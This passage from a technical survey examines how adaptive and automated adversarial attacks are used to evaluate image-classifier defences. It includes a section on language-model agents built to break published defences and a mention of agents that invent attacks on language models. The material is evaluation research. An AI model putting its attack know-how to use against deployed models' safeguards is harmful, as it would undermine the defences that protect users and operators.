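|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of L | +0.30 | −0.02 | +0.10 | | |
| Gradient of A | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.20 | | |
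| Moves with λ = 0 | Up | Down | Up | +3.36 | −2.80 |
| Moves with λ = 1 | Up | Up | Down | +1.44 | +1.20 |
| Moves with λ = 10 | Down | Up | Down | −3.36 | +2.80 |

With λ at 1, the attack achieves less than half of the possible rise in classification loss. With λ at 10, it makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. With λ at 0.1, none of the signs change, so the attack is identical to plain PGD. A tester should therefore try several values, including zero, and keep the worst case for each image, so that the joint attack cannot do worse than the plain one.

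A second term can also help the search. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, note that the first gradient may lead towards a class the attack cannot reach within the budget, even though it could reach another. They add the squared distance between the network's probabilities for the clean and altered images. This term favours classes whose probabilities have already moved most. Its weight falls steadily to zero during the attack, so the last steps optimise only the classification loss. A term aimed at a defence could follow the same schedule.

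### MIMIR

MIMIR (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a training method for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. The network first learns to rebuild clean images from attacked ones with 75% of the patches hidden. The training loss also penalises mutual information, a measure of how much the network's features reveal about the attacked image. Xu, Yu and colleagues then discard the part that rebuilds images, add a classification layer and train the network adversarially. The result is an ordinary deterministic classifier, so standard attacks should work on it as intended.

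They designed two adaptive attacks: a joint loss that adds the mutual information to cross-entropy, and a displacement attack that uses the Euclidean distance between features. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent at 8/255 for two small networks. It combines two sets of tests, apparently on the same networks, since both sets give identical results for 20-step PGD.

| Attack | ViT-S | ConViT-S |
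|---|---|---|
| None | 88.11 | 87.49 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.63 | 56.35 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 56.34 | 56.20 |
| Joint loss, 100 steps | 56.31 | 56.16 |
| Feature attack, 100 steps | 78.41 | 78.52 |
| AutoAttack | 53.18 | 52.54 |

Xu and colleagues compared a 100-step attack on the joint loss with 20-step PGD and concluded that an attacker can make some use of the mutual information. But the attack's advantage over 100-step PGD is only 3 or 4 images in 10,000, so the extra steps explain nearly all of its advantage over 20-step PGD. The mutual information term may also have had too little weight to matter. The attack used the λ from training, 0.00001, and if the term changes almost none of the gradient's signs, the attack is nearly the same as plain PGD.

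The MIMIR paper attributes the feature attack's poor result to MIMIR's features being robust and hard to separate. But on ViT-S, PGD broke at least 22% of the test images that the feature attack failed to break, with the same budget and number of steps, so the features of those images can evidently cross the decision boundary. More likely, the feature attack moved the features a long way in directions that the classification layer mostly ignores. The gap was even larger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, where the feature attack left 57.36% accuracy and 20-step PGD left 26.37%.

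The evidence for MIMIR therefore comes almost entirely from AutoAttack rather than the two adaptive attacks. Under AutoAttack, ViT-S kept 53.18% accuracy with MIMIR, 50.49% after ordinary training on hidden patches, and 26.17% when adversarial training started from scratch.

### ZeroPur

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroPur*, purify images without training an extra network. They noticed that blurring an attacked image moves its features partway back towards those of the clean image. ZeroPur first takes 10 steps that bring the image's features closer to those of its blurred copy. It then returns to the incoming image and takes 50 steps in the feature direction it has just found, with a penalty that limits how much the result differs from that image, as measured by the classifier.

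Their joint attack maximises

classifier's loss on x′ + λ · (cosine similarity between the features of x′ and those of its blurred copy).

If the two sets of features already agree, ZeroPur's first stage has nothing to correct. The ZeroPur paper reports attacks using 40 steps of PGD, with values of λ from 0 to 10,000. As λ rose, ZeroPur's advantage over the undefended classifier shrank, but the attack also fooled the undefended classifier less often. The paper concludes that the attack is strongest at λ = 0 and that an attacker gains nothing by taking ZeroPur into account.

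The attack's loss explains this result at least as well as the defence does. Like the losses used against DRAM and "reversible attacks", it measures how the image is classified before the purifier repairs it. The second term also rewards images that the purifier leaves unchanged, although the attacker only needs the purified image to be misclassified.

Liu and colleagues also ran BPDA, which was much stronger. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent at 8/255. Augmentation means altering the training images, for example by cropping or recolouring them. AutoAttack refers to the "rand" version.

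| Classifier | Augmentation in training | AutoAttack | BPDA, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 59.38 | 32.18 |
| ResNet-18 | Basic | 69.62 | 39.48 |
| ResNet-18 | Strong | 83.84 | 70.43 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | None | 59.16 | 50.54 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Basic | 68.60 | 34.42 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Strong | 82.76 | 68.50 |

Accuracy was 9 to 34 points lower under BPDA than under AutoAttack, so attackers do gain by taking the defence into account. Liu and colleagues call ZeroPur's performance under BPDA acceptable but concede in their conclusion that ZeroPur is less effective against strong adaptive attacks.

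The true values may be lower still. BPDA crudely approximated the derivative of ZeroPur's 60 optimisation steps as 1, and ZeroPur also starts from a random change to the image. An attacker could average over those random starts and use gradients from the intermediate images, as in the attack that reduced SOAP to 3.7%.

### The bit-plane defence

A computer stores each colour value as eight bits. The first three place the value within a range of 32 levels, and the last five give its position in that range. In *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, Addepalli, Vivek B.S. and colleagues (2020) trained networks to rely mainly on the first bits, because small adversarial changes mostly affect the later ones.

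The training method makes a coarse copy of each CIFAR-10 training image by adding random noise of up to 8 levels, setting the last five bits of each pixel value to zero and adding 16. A value of 100 becomes 112 three quarters of the time and 80 otherwise. The training loss penalises the squared distance between the logits of the image and its copy. Training needs no adversarial examples, so each pass through the data took 69 seconds, compared with 258 for PGD adversarial training. The trained network had a clean accuracy of 82.4%.

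Addepalli and colleagues' adaptive attack adds two terms to cross-entropy. One is the training penalty, which the attacker increases to find images on which the network is inconsistent. The other keeps the last five bits close to their value in the coarse copy. The best combination with cross-entropy left 34.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 50 steps, compared with 34.68% for PGD. The researchers do not consider this difference of 16 images statistically significant.

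They also report a lowest figure of 34.41%, which is doubtful. Their table shows that this attack used only the training penalty, with a weight of 0.5. Multiplying a single term by a positive weight doesn't change the sign of its gradient, so all positive weights should give about the same result. The table instead lists 34.58%, 34.41%, 59.16% and 35.30% for weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10, so some of these entries must be wrong.

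The cost of the added term is much clearer on two datasets of greyscale images, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The figures are accuracies in percent after 500 steps, and the training weight was 25 for clothing and 30 for digits:

| Weight of the training penalty | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain PGD) | 67.71 | 85.63 |
| 1 | 69.19 | 88.20 |
| 10 | 76.46 | 91.04 |
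| Same as in training | 78.79 | 91.26 |
| Penalty alone, without cross-entropy | About 80.2 | About 91.3 |

The attack gets steadily weaker as the penalty's weight rises. At the weight used in training, it failed on at least 11% of the clothing images on which PGD succeeded. Addepalli and colleagues took the failure of their adaptive attacks as a sign that the networks are truly robust, but these results mainly show that adding the penalty weakened the attack. Their tests of PGD itself are better evidence of robustness.

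### Telling a poor attack from a robust defence

If the search is adequate, more steps and restarts should make little difference. On the bit-plane network, increasing PGD from 50 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy only from 34.68% to 34.44%, and 1,000 random restarts on a sample of 1,000 images lowered it from 35.6% to 34.9%. A variant of the defence that used a different distance between the logits failed the same check. It had looked slightly better under 1,000-step PGD, but 100 restarts of a 500-step attack reduced its accuracy from 37.5% to 24.8%. Addepalli and colleagues attributed its apparent robustness to gradient masking.

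An attack's result can stop changing with more steps and still be wrong, because the attack may be optimising the wrong objective. Xu and colleagues ran their feature attack for 100 steps to make sure it converged, and it still missed many adversarial examples. ZeroPur's accuracy with the basic ResNet-18 was 39.88% after 10 steps of BPDA and 39.48% after 40. The small change could mean that the accuracy estimate is sound, but it could equally mean that the approximate gradient could not lead the attack to more adversarial examples.

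A larger perturbation budget should eventually drive accuracy to zero, as it did for the bit-plane network under PGD. The tester should repeat this check with the adaptive attack, because passing it with PGD does not show that an attack using a different loss works. If accuracy stays high even when a feature attack can change each pixel by half the colour range, the attack is at fault.

Gradient-free attacks can reveal misleading gradients, but only if they are strong enough. Addepalli and colleagues used SPSA, an attack based on finite differences. Their model kept 70.5% accuracy under SPSA, far more than under PGD, and they took this as evidence against gradient masking. But they ran SPSA for only five iterations, so it would probably have been weak with or without masking. They also tried 100,000 random changes to each image that the model still classified correctly under PGD, and none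 caused an error. Random sampling is a weak attack too, and Square Attack with thousands of queries would be a better test.

Loss curves help locate the fault. If the joint loss does not rise during the attack, the search is failing. If it rises while the predicted labels stay correct, the attack is probably using the wrong loss. Plotting the two terms separately shows whether the second is growing at the expense of the first. The loss must be plotted against changes to the image, because the attacker controls the image. Xu and colleagues offered smooth loss plots as evidence against gradient masking in MIMIR, but they had varied the network's weights instead.

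Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, make this kind of diagnosis more systematic. They classify failures by how they affect a gradient-based attack's optimisation. They say earlier work had overlooked two of these failures, which affect many popular attack programs. They propose six indicators that detect failures automatically and a procedure for applying the matching fixes. In tests on more than 15 models from three application areas, they used the indicators to find and correct faults in evaluations.

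By these checks, the bit-plane network probably has some real robustness, though its measured accuracy under PGD may still be a few points too high. The targeted attacks on it tried only one wrong class per image, either a random one or the least likely one, whereas AutoAttack tries all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10. On the MIMIR networks, accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD.

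### Sampling error

Small differences between attacks may also come from the choice of test images. If a tester measures a robust accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is 4.3 percentage points for 512 images, 3.1 for 1,000 and 1.0 for 10,000. For example, the bit-plane network's accuracy under 50-step PGD was 34.68% on the full test set and 35.6% on the sample of 1,000.

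If two attacks are run on separate samples of 512 images, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 6 points, because both results vary with the sample. A tester can avoid most of this uncertainty by running both attacks on the same images. Neither attack then gets an easier sample, and only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison.

On the bit-plane network, the tailored attack broke 16 more of the 10,000 images than PGD did, so it gives the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy for those images. How strongly this suggests that it is the better attack in general depends on how many images only one of the attacks broke. If there were exactly 16 such images, all broken by the tailored attack, two equally good attacks would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 33,000 comparisons. If there were 200, with 108 broken only by the tailored attack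 and 92 only by PGD, equally good attacks would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. PGD's random starting point can also change which images it breaks, so the tester should run each attack several times before attributing a small gain to the new loss.

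## Automating the search for an adaptive attack

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert effort, and the result can still be weaker than plain PGD, as the feature attack on MIMIR was. Automating the work would make tests take less effort and depend less on the tester's skill. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and must always be tuned to the particular defence, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they broke.

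That is a good argument against relying on one attack for every defence, but a weaker one against a program that tries many strategies on each defence and keeps the best, especially since existing techniques broke all thirteen defences.

### Searching over losses, gradients and attack algorithms

Two published methods share the name Adaptive AutoAttack and the abbreviation A3, but they automate different things. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, took apart adaptive attacks that people had designed by hand and built a program that recombines the pieces. It chooses among these options:

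| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Attack algorithm | FGSM, PGD, APGD, FAB, Square Attack, C&W, DeepFool or NES, each with its own settings |
| Way of running it | Random starts, repeats, EOT, a time limit, several attacks in sequence |
| Change to the network | Remove a layer, or use BPDA with one of three stand-ins |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, DLR, hinge, L1 or logit matching, with or without a target class, computed on logits or probabilities |

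DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and NES estimates gradients by finite differences. The program may compute an attack on an altered copy of the network, but it always tests the resulting images on the real defence.

There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the search works in stages:

1. Run APGD with cross-entropy on different versions of the network, first with BPDA at each possible place and then with each removable layer taken out. Keep the version on which the attack works best.
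2. Try 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images. A statistical model proposes each combination, using the results of earlier ones.
3. Keep the best 16 and test them on 200 images, then keep the best 4 and test them on 400. Select the winner.
4. Set aside the images that the winner breaks, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest until there are three attacks.

Which stand-in works better for BPDA depends on the defence, so it helps to test the options. One stand-in returns its input unchanged, and the other two are small networks that the program trains to imitate the missing step. On thermometer encoding, the unchanged input left 18.5% accuracy and the larger network left 3.7%. On a defence that uses JPEG compression, the unchanged input worked better, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared with 14.9% for the larger network.

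### Results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues compared their search with AutoAttack on 24 defended CIFAR-10 networks. They added BPDA to AutoAttack for the defences with no usable gradient, so AutoAttack had some help from a person. The table gives robust accuracies in percent for some of the networks:

| Defence | Budget | AutoAttack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading adversarially trained networks | about 8/255 | 57.14 to 62.80 | 57.16 to 62.79 |
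| Feature Scatter | 8/255 | 36.74 | 37.11 |
| Image transformations | 4/255 | 22.30 | 12.14 |
| Adversarial training with random rotation | 8/255 | 49.53 | 41.99 |
| Classifier that can also generate images | 8/255 | 5.15 | 5.16 |
| Same classifier with JPEG compression and distorted outputs | 8/255 | 15.27 | 5.24 |
| Detector that rejects low-confidence images | 0.03 | 77.64 | 39.54 |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91 | 63.56 |

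The search gained almost nothing on the adversarially trained networks. It gained most on defences with detectors, random components or misleading gradients, which break AutoAttack's assumptions. The classifier with distorted outputs is the clearest example. The defence's added components seemed to raise robust accuracy from about 5% to 15%, but when the search removed the layer that distorted the outputs, robust accuracy fell back to almost exactly that of the unprotected classifier.

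Yao and colleagues report that the search beat AutoAttack by 3.0 to 50.8 points on ten defences. The two largest gains needed more computation than the default settings allow. For k-winners-take-all, they raised the time limit for each attack to 30 seconds per image, from the usual 3 seconds or less. Accuracy fell from 63.56% to 17.70%, but the attack took 2,280 minutes, compared with 157 for AutoAttack. For the detector, they let the search combine eight attacks instead of three, and accuracy fell from 39.54% to 26.87%. At the default settings, the search still beat AutoAttack by at least 3 points on nine defences, and the largest gain was 38 points.

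On the other 14 defences, the two methods were within a point of each other, and the attacks from the search typically ran about twice as fast, excluding the time spent searching. On one leading network, the finished attack took 226 minutes and AutoAttack took 818, but the search for that attack had already taken 761.

The search also compared well with some attacks designed by hand. The designers of the low-confidence detector had written their own adaptive attack, which reduced accuracy to 36.9%, or to 31.6% when combined with gradient-free attacks. The search reduced accuracy to 26.87% without the special technique in the designers' attack. One of the attacks the search selected used a hinge loss, which compares the two leading classes and so resembles the designers' objective.

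The search found attacks nearly as strong as those of Tramèr and colleagues. On another detector, Tramèr and colleagues had reduced robust accuracy to 0%, while the search reduced it to 3.07%. The search chose a fairly weak version of PGD, which worked because it did not make the network suspiciously confident. Tramèr and colleagues had also used finite differences to reduce the robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all with adversarial training to 0.16% at 8/255. Yao and colleagues removed NES from the options to see whether the search could find a different effective attack, and it reduced robust accuracy to 2.31%.

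AutoAttack left 5.40% in that test. The 18.50% given for it in earlier sections came from a different network, so the change of network probably accounts for most of the apparent gap between AutoAttack and the handmade attack on this defence.

### Adapting the starting points and the number of steps

The other A3, from *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, keeps the loss and the gradients as they are. It is a version of PGD with a margin loss and many restarts that adapts where each restart begins and which images receive more steps.

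Each restart first moves the image for seven steps to raise a weighted sum of the logits:

w₁ · (logit of class 1) + … + w₁₀ · (logit of class 10).

An earlier method drew the weights at random every time. This one does so only on the first restart, and records which weights led to adversarial examples. On later restarts, it biases the weights for the correct class and one other class towards the signs that worked before, and draws the rest at random.

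The useful weight signs differ between networks. On some, the best starting points came from raising the correct class's logit, although an attacker normally wants to lower it. The paper suggests gradient masking as a possible reason. On the network with manifold regularisation, accuracy under attack was 9.99% with random weights, 7.75% with adapted weights, and 24.82% with the signs deliberately reversed. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, adapting the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

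The method also stops attacking difficult images. Before each restart, it ranks the remaining images by loss and drops those with the lowest. The share dropped starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points each time until it reaches 90% or more. The number of attack steps on the images that remain rises from 25 to 50. Dropped images count as robust, so the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

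On 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 networks, this A3 always reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did, but only by about 0.1 points on average. Its larger benefit was speed, as it ran images through the network about a tenth as often and computed about a fifth as many gradients. The saving was smaller on harder cases such as Feature Scatter, where it needed just over a third as many runs through the network as AutoAttack and reduced accuracy to 36.31%, compared with AutoAttack's 36.62%.

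Only the search by Yao and colleagues adapts to how a defence works, because it can replace a missing gradient, remove a layer or change the loss. The 2022 method learns which starting points suit a network and uses computation more efficiently. If a defence rounds colour values and the gradient is zero, better starting directions don't help, because the method needs a gradient to move towards them. Its tests against AutoAttack give no information about such defences.

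### Automatically built ensembles and margin decomposition

AutoAttack's designers chose its four components by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, leave the choice to a program called AutoAE. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

(additional share of images broken) / (number of steps).

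Suppose attack A breaks 30 of 100 images in 50 steps and attack B breaks 40 in 100 steps. AutoAE picks A first, because it breaks 0.6 images per step and B only 0.4. Suppose B would then break 15 of the remaining images in 100 steps, and a third attack, C, would break 12 in 50. AutoAE adds C next, because it breaks 0.24 images per step and B only 0.15. Liu and colleagues prove that the ensemble achieves at least 63% of the best success rate possible with the same attacks and number of steps. The guarantee covers only the network and images used to build the ensemble.

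They built one ensemble for ℓ∞ budgets and one for ℓ2 budgets, each on a single adversarially trained network, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. The construction is automatic, but the resulting attacks are fixed. The new ensembles matched or beat the earlier ones on all but one defence and improved on the best known figure for 29. The improvements were small, with accuracy on the top nine CIFAR-10 networks 0.01 to 0.09 points lower than under AutoAttack.

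The margin decomposition attack addresses imbalanced gradients, which occur when one of the two logits in a margin loss has a much steeper gradient than the other. The steeper gradient determines nearly all the signs in the combined gradient, so PGD makes little use of the other logit. The attack works on the two terms separately before combining them. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that the attack was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, though that count does not show how large the gains were.

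### Language-model agents

All these programs need a defence that already runs and accepts images in a standard form. A person usually has to get it to that point by reading the code, installing old software and finding where the gradient is lost. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can do this work too. The model was set up as an agent, meaning it can read files, run code and use the results to decide what to do next.

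The agent receives the defence's paper, its code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget, and it succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its clean accuracy. The benchmark has two sets of defences. One contains 51 implementations from 46 published papers, as researchers released them. The other contains 24 published defences that the makers of a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse.

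General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works through four stages, and tried it with several language models. The table shows how many of the defences two models from the company Anthropic got through at each stage:

| Stage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image (51 real defences) | 15 | 31 |
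| Make it differentiable | 12 | 22 |
| Attack it with one gradient step | 8 | 13 |
| Break it with PGD | 6 | 11 |
| Break it (24 simplified defences) | 18 | 13 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but only about 12% of the real ones (six of 51), though one figure caption in the paper gives nine, or about 18%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real defences, about 21%, but fewer of the simplified ones, 54%. The two sets do not contain exactly the same defences, so the difficulty of the code may not explain the whole gap between real and simplified results.

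The difficulty of obtaining a usable gradient probably explains many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on real defences. Of the 40 it failed to break, it got stuck on 29 before it had a gradient to follow. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. When gradients were misleading, the agent did not find the correct repair. In one case it replaced a missing gradient with the gradient of the sum of all the pixels, which runs without errors but is unrelated to the label. Giving the model a published attack on the same defence did not help much either.

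The success rate also cannot reach 100% if any of the defences are truly robust. The leading network on RobustBench keeps more than three quarters of its clean accuracy under the best known attack, so even that attack would fail the test in Carlini and colleagues' benchmark. They limited the number of adversarially trained networks in the benchmark but included some.

A later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, reports that a combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. Both rates had risen, but the gap was still 50 points. Newer language models may well do better. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although the targets were language models and the agents had a clear score to improve.

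### How far automation is possible

Yao and colleagues expect people to keep inventing new kinds of attack and adding them to the search, which can only recombine the pieces it has. But they show that a program can choose a loss, replace a gradient or remove a layer to suit a particular defence, and can sometimes do this better than the defence's own designers. If Tramèr and colleagues mean that every defence needs a person to tune the attack, these results are evidence against that claim.

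Their claim is more convincing as a warning about defences that survive an automated search. If the search finds nothing new, it may lack a piece that the attack needs. In the two direct comparisons with Tramèr and colleagues, the program's attacks left the defences' accuracy 2 to 3 points higher than the attacks designed by people had. In one of these comparisons, the missing piece was known because Yao and colleagues had removed it. With a new defence, nobody can say in advance which pieces the search will need.
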